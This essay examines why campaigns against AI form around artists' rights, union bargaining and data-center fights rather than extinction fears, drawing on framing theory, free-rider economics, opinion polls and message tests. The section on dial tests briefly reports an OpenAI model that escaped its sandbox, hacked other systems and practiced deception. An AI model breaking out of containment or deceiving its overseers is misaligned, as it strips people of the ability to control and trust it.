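# Why popular opposition to AI organizes around art and labor instead of catastrophe

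## How grievances become movements and movements become coalitions

Popular opposition to artificial intelligence (AI) consists of campaigns by people outside the AI industry to stop the technology, slow it down or set terms for its use. Most began in 2023 or later, after chatbots and image generators had reached the general public. Writers and illustrators object to companies that train AI on their work without asking. Unions bargain over jobs, pay and surveillance. Residents of small towns fight the construction of data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. A smaller number of people campaign because they think AI could kill everyone.

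Three kinds of actor matter most in explaining why some of these fears became organized sooner than others. In artist-led campaigns, writers, performers, musicians, illustrators and their unions or trade bodies organize over AI. Labor unions in other trades, including those of taxi drivers, tend to see AI as another round of automation. Catastrophic-risk advocates campaign mainly to prevent mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of control, and many of them particularly fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. These groups sometimes back the same measure. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, endorsed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* (2026).

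Many people tell pollsters they fear an AI catastrophe, but strikes, lawsuits and local campaigns against AI have mostly been about other harms. On March 21, 2026, about 200 people came to a protest in San Francisco called "Stop the AI Race". Understanding AI called it the largest AI safety protest in US history; earlier ones had drawn closer to 25. Six months before, hundreds of people had come to a planning meeting about a single data center in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. More than a hundred of them spoke against the data center, and the meeting ran past two in the morning.

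The San Francisco crowd was small partly by choice. Its head organizer, Michaël Trazzi, told Understanding AI that the organizers wanted to make a request that employees of AI companies could support, and had not tried to maximize turnout. Catastrophic-risk advocates have usually preferred research and persuading elites to public protest. Still, the township of Howell drew as large a crowd as a metropolitan area of several million. Data center fights like Howell's and the extinction warnings of September 2026 both complicate the claim that opposition organizes around art and labor.

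### Concern, salience and mobilization

Much confusion about public fear of AI comes from treating concern, salience and mobilization as the same thing. Concern is what people tell pollsters they worry about. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the issues they care about. Mobilization is acting on a grievance publicly or at some personal sacrifice, such as by striking, suing, protesting, petitioning or changing a vote. A person can tell a pollster that AI might end humanity, rank it well below rent and health insurance, and never attend a meeting about any of them.

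In *Talking Politics* (1992), the sociologist William Gamson lists ordinary reasons why people who agree with a cause don't take part. They may doubt that anything can change, have a sick child to look after, have no friends in the movement, or think the political moment is wrong.

Suffering a harm does not necessarily make people see it as a more serious problem for society. Gamson's *Constructing Social Protest* (1995) reviews research in which crime victims rated crime no more serious a problem for society than other people did. It also describes an experiment by the political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder, who showed people edited television news with no, some or a lot of coverage of civil rights, unemployment and Social Security, then asked them to name the country's most important problems. Heavier coverage of civil rights affected Black viewers' answers more than white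 viewers', and coverage of Social Security affected the elderly more than the young. Coverage of unemployment affected people without jobs no more than people with them. Gamson thinks this is because being Black or old gives people a sense of "we", and being unemployed does not. If that holds for AI, "screenwriters" is a good basis for a movement and "people whose jobs AI may take" is a poor one, however many of them there are.

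### What a frame has to do

A movement's frame is its account of what is wrong, who is to blame, what should be done and why anyone should act. Sociologists took the idea from Erving Goffman's *Frame Analysis* (1974) and applied it to protest. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) calls the account of the problem and its cause diagnostic framing, the proposed remedy prognostic framing, and the reason to join motivational framing, a scheme Benford and Snow first set out in 1988. People can agree with a movement's diagnosis and remedy without acting on them, so the movement also needs motivational framing.

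An illustrator might argue that a company copied her pictures to build a product that undercuts her, that it should ask permission and pay, and that other artists should join the lawsuit now because the courts are setting the rule. A catastrophic-risk advocate might argue that companies are racing to build machines they will not be able to control, that governments should agree to stop them, and that people should act now because nobody gets a second try. Both frames are complete, with a problem, a remedy and a reason to act. The extinction frame looks stronger in theory because the harm is larger and reaches everyone.

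Benford's research on the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, probably the nearest precedent for a campaign against extinction, suggests why how things look on paper is a poor guide to practice. Peace groups agreed on the danger but fought bitterly over its cause. Some blamed moral decline or runaway technology, others the defense industry, capitalism, an outdated system of rival states, or one or both superpowers. Talk of how severe and urgent the threat was also weakened activists' sense that they could do anything about it, and they compensated by appealing to duty. A campaign that spends most of its effort proving that AI will soon kill everyone runs the same risk with its own supporters.

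People also divide over remedies. Opponents of the death penalty in the United States split into abolitionists, who wanted to end it, and litigators, who worked to save their clients one at a time. A union that wants a contract clause and a group that wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence are at least as far apart.

Frame theorists say that a frame "resonates" when it persuades its intended audience. Benford and Snow trace this to the frame's credibility and its relevance to the audience's lives. Credibility depends on whether a movement's conduct matches its claims, whether supporters can point to real evidence, and whether the audience trusts the speakers. Relevance depends on how much the audience cares about the values at stake, whether the frame matches their daily experience, and whether it fits stories already familiar in their culture. Decades of films about rebellious machines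 have made the extinction story familiar, but little in daily experience supports it, whereas a translator who has lost a client to AI has felt the threat to jobs directly. The speakers who warn of extinction both help and hurt the frame's credibility. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, have warned of catastrophe, but so have Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run AI companies, and some opponents of the industry dismiss such warnings as hype that serves it.

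### Somebody to be angry at

An injustice frame blames identifiable people for wrongly harming others, which gives anger a target. Gamson argues that the target must be concrete, even if it is the wrong one, since people don't organize against misfortunes like bad weather. The target need not be malicious, and a company's greed or indifference is enough. He thinks a frame also needs agency, the belief that "we" can change something, and identity, a "we" opposed to some "they". Appeals on behalf of all humankind tend to lack the "they". The enemy becomes war, hunger or pollution, and everyone is asked only to take personal responsibility.

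A warning about human extinction can easily lack a concrete target, but it doesn't have to. The protesters of March 2026 targeted the AI company Anthropic, giving speeches outside its headquarters and addressing its employees. But they could not point to anyone already hurt by the catastrophe they feared.

Gamson held that every frame for collective action is an injustice frame. Benford and Snow find little support for this, since many religious and self-help movements seem to have no such frame. But they agree that injustice frames are very common in movements for political or economic change.

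*What Strikes the Responsive Chord?* (Ketelaars, 2016) tested the claim about targets by comparing organizers' platforms for 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom with the reasons that more than 5,000 participants gave in their own words. When organizers blamed a specific person or organization, 35% of participants on average repeated the blame. The share fell to 22% for a general actor such as "banks" and 13% for an abstract cause such as "the economic system". Participants also repeated claims about daily life more often than more distant claims (13% compared with 7%). Environmental groups, whose subject most resembles a distant catastrophe, built 18% of their claims around daily life, compared with 61% in protests over austerity. The study shows which claims protesters repeat, but it cannot show that those claims led them to protest, because it covered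 only people who had already turned up and left out campaigns that drew hardly anyone.

Assigning blame for AI's effects takes some work. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts by computer and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They describe four challenges that people use frames to meet, one of which is attributing responsibility for AI's effects on society. Their interviewees worked in the field, however, and people outside it may be satisfied with blaming "the tech companies."

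### Joining one grievance to another

In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986) hold that people take part in a movement only if its frame fits their own view to some degree. Organizers can create this fit in four ways. Frame bridging links two separate grievances through a shared account so that their supporters can act together. "AI companies take what they want without asking" could cover both taking a novelist's books and gambling with everyone's future. Frame amplification emphasizes a value the audience already holds, such as the worth of human creativity. Frame extension adds an issue from outside a movement's main interests to draw in new people. The speeches in San Francisco about chatbots that encourage teenagers to commit suicide could be read this way. Frame transformation replaces an old understanding with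 a new one, for example by convincing someone who regards AI as an overpriced gadget that it might escape human control.

Bridging requires the least change from people, because nobody has to change their mind about the original complaint. In the late 1980s, West German activists against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund used it to bring in peace, ecology, women's, neighborhood and labor groups. The sociologists Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, who studied that campaign, proposed that the more problems a frame covers, the more groups it can reach, provided people can see a plausible connection among the problems. Extension is riskier. In studies that Benford and Snow review, it set off quarrels inside movements over ideological purity and turf.

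### Why a grievance is not enough

McCarthy and Zald (1977) complained in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* that earlier scholars had normally assumed a close link between people's grievances and the growth or decline of a movement. They proposed resource mobilization theory, which starts from the idea that grievances are always plentiful and that what varies is who has the money, staff, premises and connections to act on them.

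Olson (1965) observed in *The Logic of Collective Action* that when a group wins something all its members will enjoy, such as higher wages or a safer technology, those who did nothing enjoy it too. Each member therefore has a reason to "free ride", or let the others do the work. Olson argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not contribute unless somebody compels them or offers a "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that depends on whether they personally took part.

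Suppose a union of 10,000 members wants a contract clause on AI that is worth $2,000 to each member, and the campaign for it costs $500,000. Suppose also that 10 million strangers who worry about AI catastrophe want a safety law that each of them values at $1,000, and their campaign costs $10 million. Full funding would raise the chance of winning by 50 percentage points for the union and by 10 for the strangers. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds under most changes to them.

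| | Union member | Worried stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contribution | $50 | $20 |
| Share of the campaign's cost | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Rise in the chance of winning | 0.005 percentage points | 0.00002 percentage points |
| Expected gain to the contributor | 10 cents | 0.02 cents |
| Expected gain to the whole group | $1,000 | $2,000 |

Both contributions are excellent value for the group but a waste of money for a selfish contributor, so the union member has much the same reason to free ride as the stranger does. But the union dealt with this problem years ago by collecting dues. At $600 a year from each member, it has $6 million, along with lawyers, elected officers, a membership list and a way to call a vote. It can spend $500,000 on AI without asking for a single volunteer. Olson made the general point that a group already organized for some other purpose is already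 paying the costs of organization. If one in every thousand of the strangers gave $20, their campaign would have $200,000 from 10,000 donors, as many people as the union has members, but somebody would have had to find those donors first.

The scale of the catastrophe changes this less than one would think. A stranger who valued the law at $100,000, because it might save her life, would still expect only two cents back on her $20. Caring about other people does change it, since an altruist counts the gain to the whole group. Olson conceded that his theory was not particularly useful for philanthropic and religious organizations, and catastrophic-risk advocacy looks more like those than like a union.

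Collective action can also happen when a small subgroup gains enough from acting to go ahead while everyone else rides free, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains. This route may suit a movement that drew only 200 marchers in March 2026 but whose prominent members included the head of a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections.

Sociologists never fully accepted the economic explanation of collective action. *Utilitarian Logic in the Resource Mobilization Perspective*, a critique from the late 1970s, opens with "Beware of economists bearing gifts" and emphasizes solidarity, loyalty, responsibility and urgency instead. People do strike and march for these reasons, but sharing a workplace or profession builds more loyalty than sharing a worry with strangers, so unions and artists have an advantage under this explanation too.

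### When organizations ally

A coalition is a set of separate organizations that coordinate on a shared goal while keeping their own aims and members. *Strategic Alliances* (2010), edited by the sociologists Nella Van Dyke and Holly McCammon, collects research on how coalitions form. The conditions include earlier ties between the groups, compatible beliefs, spare resources, and a threat or opportunity that makes acting alone look worse. In a study of protest by American college students from 1930 to 1990, Van Dyke found that local threats brought together groups within one movement, while threats to several constituencies at once produced alliances across movements. A federal law that overrode every state's AI rules would threaten several constituencies at once.

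How long an alliance lasts depends partly on which beliefs its members disagree about. The political scientist Paul Sabatier, who developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s, sorted beliefs by how hard they are to give up. Core beliefs include basic values and views on how serious a policy problem is, what causes it and who should have authority over it. Secondary beliefs concern details such as budgets, deadlines and reporting rules. Allies can bargain over secondary beliefs for years but seldom bargain over core ones.

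Some of the disagreement about AI is over core beliefs. Many catastrophic-risk advocates worry because the technology is advancing so fast, but many on the left think companies exaggerate its pace. When Senator Bernie Sanders began calling AI a threat to human survival, the labor journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that this was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". The discomfort is mutual. In February 2026, Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, went to a British protest organized jointly by the safety group Pause AI and the left-leaning Pull the Plug. He later complained of a generic hostility to big tech that he did not want to support. On Sabatier's account, groups this far apart should find it easier to support a single bill together than to agree on a program.

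Some alliances don't require shared beliefs. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described the "bootleggers and Baptists" behind laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supplied the moral argument, while bootleggers profited by selling liquor illegally when the stores were shut, and the two groups never had to meet. Likewise, a record company that hopes to sell AI licenses for its catalog can support the same copyright bill as a musician who opposes all AI training. Knowing who gains from a campaign is useful, but their gain does not make the moral argument wrong.

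### Guarding against hindsight

Benford, who helped build framing theory, also made the main objection to it in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* (1997). He complained that scholars tended to start with a successful movement, identify the frame its activists had used, and credit the frame for the success. Hardly anybody studied frames that had failed. He also listed dozens of frames that researchers had named, from "killer drunk" to "feuding neighbors", as evidence that they had done more labeling than explaining. If we apply the theory carelessly to AI, we argue in a circle, claiming that artists organized because their frame resonated and citing their organizing as proof that it resonated.

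The remedy is to compare cases, especially ones that are alike in most respects. Ketelaars compares two Dutch student protests against the same education cuts, run by largely the same organizers. In Amsterdam in May 2010, the organizers spoke mostly about the knowledge economy and blamed the government and politics in general. In The Hague eight months later, they spoke more about students' own lives and named the responsible state secretary, Halbe Zijlstra. Participants' reasons for protesting matched the organizers' more closely in The Hague.

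AI allows comparisons between projects that draw opposition and projects that don't. Residents fight data centers, for instance, while many of the factories that make the centers' servers and electrical gear meet almost no opposition. The comparison should also include campaigns that stayed small, not just those that won.

Asking the same five questions about every campaign makes it harder to fit the explanation to the result. The questions about blame, remedy and nearness test whether the way a campaign frames its grievance explains the result. The questions about existing organization and leverage test the rival explanation, that artists and workers moved first because they had the means, regardless of how they framed the issue.

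1. Whom do the campaigners blame? A named company or official should stir more anger than "technology" or "the race".
2. What remedy do they ask for? One employer can grant a contract clause and one planning board can refuse a permit. A worldwide halt needs many governments.
3. How near is the harm, both in time and to the daily lives of the people the campaign wants to reach?
4. What organization already existed, with members, money and staff, before AI became its concern?
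5. What leverage did it have? A union can withhold labor, a copyright holder can sue, and residents can threaten a council's seats. People with none of these have to persuade somebody who does.

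## What polls and experiments show about fear of AI and willingness to act

In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Several pollsters asked about this again in the autumn of 2026, as people inside the AI industry publicly warned of extinction, and all of them found widespread worry.

About two thirds of the more than 2,000 adults Politico surveyed in September saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, as Landymore reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). While 17% were "almost certain" that it could, 22% put the risk at very small or nil. Two weeks later, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.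 In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though most wanted companies to slow AI development, not stop it. In October, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, as Bull reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

The questions behind the 53%, two thirds and 73% figures are worded too differently for the figures to show a rising trend. Agreeing that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival is a weak claim, and a "moderate" chance may mean 5% to one respondent and 50% to another. Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September 2026, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, almost the same as in March. The question is about daily life and not survival, but the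 similar results are a reason for some caution about how far the September warnings changed people's minds.

Support falls as the remedy gets more drastic. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Politico found that 48% favored an outright pause. Campaigners against catastrophic AI risk therefore start with a public that shares their worry and accepts a fair part of their program.

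### Did the fear of losing control fade before 2026?

Some campaigners believe that the public has become less worried about losing control of AI. They cite a survey by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to mobilize the public over AI, as evidence that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which two Seismic staff members helped write, puts the concern at a steady level of about 60% and cites the same survey among its evidence.

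Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. A single survey cannot show a two-year decline, so the 67% probably comes from an earlier poll that asked a different question. "Steady" better describes the period up to mid-2025, although Trippenbach and colleagues concede that some other polls found worry about AI's harms declining. The polls of autumn 2026 show no collapse in fear since then.

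### Whom people blame

Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm themselves. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. This may help anyone trying to build an injustice frame, since a person who misuses AI can be guilty in a way that a runaway program cannot. But the question didn't specify who the guilty people were, and they could be terrorists, hackers, foreign governments or the AI companies. Someone who mainly fears hackers might want more from the police, or even want the companies to build better defenses faster.

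Catastrophic-risk advocates who want the public to be angry with AI companies have to persuade people both that AI is dangerous and that its makers knew this and went ahead anyway. An illustrator doesn't have to make either argument, because her complaint is about something the company itself did.

AI companies are at least a plausible target. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% had not much. In Seismic's survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. This distrust can also hurt the extinction frame, since 26% of Politico's respondents saw the industry's own warnings as a marketing stunt. In *UK Compass*, a June 2026 study of British opinion that included a survey of 2,774 adults, the strongest of five policy messages were those that named who was responsible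 and what should happen next. Benford and Snow's theory would predict this, since such messages supply both a diagnosis and a remedy.

### From worry to action

People in Seismic's survey ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among the world's problems. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is because most people see AI as one part of a system that is making their lives more pressured and less stable, rather than as a separate problem. That would explain why poorer respondents worried about AI more than richer ones did. If they are right, a movement "against AI" is asking people to single out one part of a larger complaint.

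Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, compared what people said they would do with what they did. In October and November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and offered them a choice of an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition about AI and automation. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, and at the end of the survey these people could click through to the real petition on Change.org. About 3% of the sample signed, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would.

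Before offering the petitions, Battiston and colleagues had some participants read a statement by a fictitious politician. A gloomy version, which predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. An optimistic version and a balanced one each reduced willingness to sign by about three points. When the researchers surveyed some of the participants again about two months later, they no longer found an effect on policy preferences.

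A speech about lost jobs made people want more from politicians but did not make them readier to act themselves. The researchers think parties avoid the subject because politicizing it brings them so little. There are two reasons not to make too much of this. The speeches didn't blame a named company for a particular wrong. And although 3% is a small share of a survey, Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the whole US population would produce 6.8 million signatures.

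Some people act on their worries in private. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reported that 42% of 2,055 British adults surveyed in June 2026 deliberately limited their use of AI, mostly because of concerns about privacy and security. These private decisions aren't mobilization, because nobody else joins in and a company that loses a user this way may never learn why.

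### The American message test

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which worries would get people to act. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk (here, human extinction), inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On October 20 and 21, 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the one most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to.

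Pollsters call this best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. People can't rate everything as important because they have to reject one message each time they favor another. With this many respondents and questions, each message would appear about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is to count how often people picked it as most motivating, subtract how often they picked it as least motivating, and divide by the number of times it appeared. Here is an example with three invented messages.

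| Message | Appearances | Picked as most motivating | Picked as least motivating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,500 | 1,225 | 525 | +20% |
| B | 3,500 | 875 | 875 | 0 |
| C | 3,500 | 490 | 1,330 | −24% |

Every question yields one "most" and one "least", so if all 18 messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. A negative score therefore means that a message did worse than the others on the list. The scores don't show whether a message put people off or whether anyone would actually have signed anything. Message C, which scored lowest, was still chosen over three other messages 490 times. A campaign that needs a few thousand committed volunteers might reasonably care more about those 490 choices than about the average.

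In the real test, jobs had the highest average score and children came second. The three messages about children also varied least, so that theme seems to work however a campaigner words it. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Inequality, mental health and extinction more often came out as least motivating, and extinction scored lowest. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of six. Much of the poor result for mental health came from one message, about a good AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme averaged zero.

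Three messages per theme is not many, and the mental health result shows how much a single bad line can hurt. Better-written messages about extinction might perform much better. But Trippenbach and colleagues varied the approach within themes and concluded that the subject mattered more than the style.

Averages across the whole population may also be a poor guide, because most people never protest about anything. Seismic sorted its respondents in the five countries into 20 groups by attitude and picked out five that were ready to take civic action and were either unusually worried about AI or felt that it threatened their own jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend concentrating on two of these. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million people, are fairly affluent, somewhat older and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and worry more about future generations than about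 their own jobs. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million, may be among the best recruits for a campaign against AI companies even though they are keen users of AI. They protest much more often than the average citizen and are twice as likely as the average respondent to think that AI could soon do almost everything in their job.

### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, set out to close what it called a "mobilization gap" between concern about AI and participation in campaigns. In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back research projects, it promised to measure intentions as well as actions such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. The trial that followed, in March 2026, tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 British adults. The topics included environmental damage, job losses, surveillance,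 biased algorithms and extinction.

The lab's researchers explained in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) that environmental harm was the strongest argument and extinction the weakest. On the lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14. The score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each argument relative to the strongest one. If so, the 14 means that extinction scored about a seventh as high as environmental harm, not that 14% of readers were willing to act. Environmental harm would also score 100 even if it raised people's willingness to act only a little.

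The petition is a better measure of absolute effects. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Only 3% signed in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, probably in part because participants had to leave the survey and sign publicly on another website. People will evidently act on AI if someone asks them at the right moment and makes it easy. But the figure combines participants who read different arguments, so it cannot show that arguments about environmental harm produced more signatures than arguments about extinction.

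Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety, as one would expect from Gamson's account of injustice frames. This is weaker evidence than the ranking because researchers could randomly assign the arguments but not the anger. People who were already inclined to act may simply have been angrier. Participants were also readier to act on harms happening now and on harms to people for whom they felt responsible.

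### Why the two tests disagree about jobs

The studies disagree partly because they tested different themes. The American study left out the environment, which was the strongest argument in the British one. Jobs could therefore rank first of six themes in the American study and still trail the environment in the British one, even if people in both countries held the same views. The countries also differ, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that inflation and the cost of living made Americans especially sensitive to messages about work.

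The remaining difference may come from what each study asked people to do. The American study asked respondents to compare messages and predict which would move them, while the British trial came closer to measuring what people did after reading an argument. Job loss may do better on the first kind of test, and the American focus groups suggest why. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected the risk with politics, and they tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. According to Waging Nonviolence, job displacement is likewise the AI issue people mention most without prompting, even though it ranked well below the environment as a reason to act. People who see a problem as their own responsibility may be less likely to protest about it. Unions address this by turning a member's private problem into an item for bargaining.

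The American test included no message about art, so it offers no evidence for or against the idea that creative work is an especially good subject for mobilizing the general public. Strikes by writers and lawsuits by illustrators depend on the commitment of those workers, which a national sample of adults isn't designed to measure.

Both tests also took place before September 2026. Extinction scored low in both, but the public had not yet heard people in the AI industry warn of it week after week, so a repeat could come out differently.

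The computer scientist Andrew Ng objects to the purpose of such research. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, but is troubled by organizations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. He singles out a large British study, apparently Social Change Lab's, and predicts a flood of one-sided claims about warfare and the environment. His complaint about how campaigners might use the findings is fair, but it gives no reason to think the findings are wrong, and he relies on them himself to predict what campaigners will say.

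Trippenbach and colleagues come from Seismic, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They had reason to hope extinction would rank high, so its last place is more believable. Social Change Lab wanted evidence that AI safety campaigners could use, but its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, and the article in Waging Nonviolence uses the trial to urge climate organizers and donors to take up data centers. The environmental result suits that audience well. It would help if researchers with no stake in the result repeated the trial.

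### Fearing two things at once

Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them much more, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They were testing whether extinction warnings distract people from the harms AI is already doing, as critics of those warnings often say. Some participants read headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

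This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to bridge the two grievances, because supporters don't have to give up one fear to take on the other. The experiments measured worry, however, and people can worry about two things at once more easily than they can split money, news coverage or regulators' time between them. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and political agendas. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential AI governance agendas can push documented harms out of view. A union officer who resents extinction talk may therefore be right that it distracts a Senate committee from other harms, even if she is wrong that it distracts voters.

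The message-testing firm Engagious tried combining familiar harms and catastrophe in a single story about AI. In a dial test, participants turn a dial or move a slider as they listen to show researchers which lines win them over and which lose them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The firm planned to earn some trust by beginning with harms that people already recognized, such as lost jobs, data centers, damage to children and invasions of privacy, before moving on to catastrophe and then to regulation.

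In the first round, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as proof that the danger was real. This worked fairly well with liberals and failed with conservatives. Before the second round, the full story emerged about an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and practiced deception. Engagious calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the AI company of that name. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The danger had sounded like conjecture in July, but now it struck them as real, and they began to bring up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* themselves.

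The change in reaction is striking, but it comes from a few focus groups, and Engagious changed other things at the same time. The new script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, which participants responded to much better. No comparison group heard the future harms first, so the tests cannot show that the order mattered. Still, they suggest that an actual event persuades skeptical people better than an expert's prediction, at least when the expert is selling the product.

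Participants in the first round supported the same six policies whether or not they feared catastrophe. These included federal risk tests for AI systems, a requirement that AI labs report incidents, and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. This fits Sabatier's idea that people with different core beliefs can still agree on particular measures, so a campaigner who only wants votes for a testing law may not need to persuade anyone that AI could cause extinction.

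### Why extinction might be a hard message

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to move people. They acknowledge that they borrowed all three from research on other subjects and tested none of them on AI.

The first explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, we respond defensively to reminders that we will die, by dismissing them or clinging harder to what we already believe. A slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would then drive away the people it was meant to recruit. The American message test fits this explanation rather badly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people in enormous numbers, did better than messages about extinction. The focus groups kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, teenagers who killed themselves after using chatbots,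 and children were the second-strongest theme. Death clearly doesn't always put people off. Perhaps danger to someone else's child is easier to face than one's own death, but nobody has tested that either.

The second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. In many extinction scenarios, AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, so the danger seems remote until shortly before it arrives. People who expect steady progress will find this absurd. The nearest thing to a test is an experiment on forecasts of automation, published in *The Journal of Politics*. Participants read that experts expected machines to be able to replace workers in many professions by a certain date, which varied by group. Only the forecast for 2060 significantly raised their worry about losing jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. The researchers think the later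 date may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

That finding is consistent with a poor grasp of exponential growth, but ordinary skepticism about hype would also explain it. It also complicates the advice that campaigners should always stress how near a harm is. Stressing nearness helps when people can already see the harm, but if they have to take someone's word for it, an early date may only make the speaker less believable.

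The third reason is the self-reference effect, the tendency to engage more readily with information that connects to one's own life. Trippenbach and colleagues support it with Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after hundreds of experts and executives signed a statement on the risk in May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 with the news of Adam Raine's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The researchers admit that search data is volatile and a weak guide to lasting mobilization. They also address a possible counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which moved public opinion about nuclear war even though no viewer had lived through one. They reply that Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War were still within living memory.

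Personal experience cannot fully explain which arguments work. The environmental argument did best in the British trial, though most participants had presumably never lived near a data center. They had seen years of news about power, water and climate, so the argument only had to connect AI with something they already believed. Engagious found something similar, since an incident that had affected none of the participants still changed their view of catastrophe. Credibility, which Benford and Snow already counted among the things that make a frame resonate, can explain both results without any special theory about death or mathematics.

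A fourth possibility is that people believe the warning but don't see what they can do about it. Benford found this sense of powerlessness among nuclear disarmament activists, and it would explain why so few people march even though 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same extinction message, adding a specific, winnable request for half of them, and comparing how many in each group sign.

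## The Hollywood strikes of 2023 and later union action on AI

The screenwriters who went on strike in May 2023 had specific demands about AI and knew who could grant them. But when leaders of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents about 11,500 film and television writers, began choosing priorities for a new contract at the end of 2022, generative AI was not among them, according to Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* (2024). A few board members were worried about it, but the union was mainly concerned with minimum pay, the number of writers on each show, and residuals, the payments writers receive when a studio reuses their work.

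Writers were angry about their pay and working conditions before ChatGPT came out. Streaming services were ordering shorter seasons and hiring fewer writers for fewer weeks, and half of television writers were earning the union minimum, up from a third in 2013–14. David Goodman, who co-chaired the union's negotiating committee, told Brookings that writers tried ChatGPT casually, were impressed, and began to wonder whether a better version could produce scripts without them.

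### How a refusal turned AI into a strike issue

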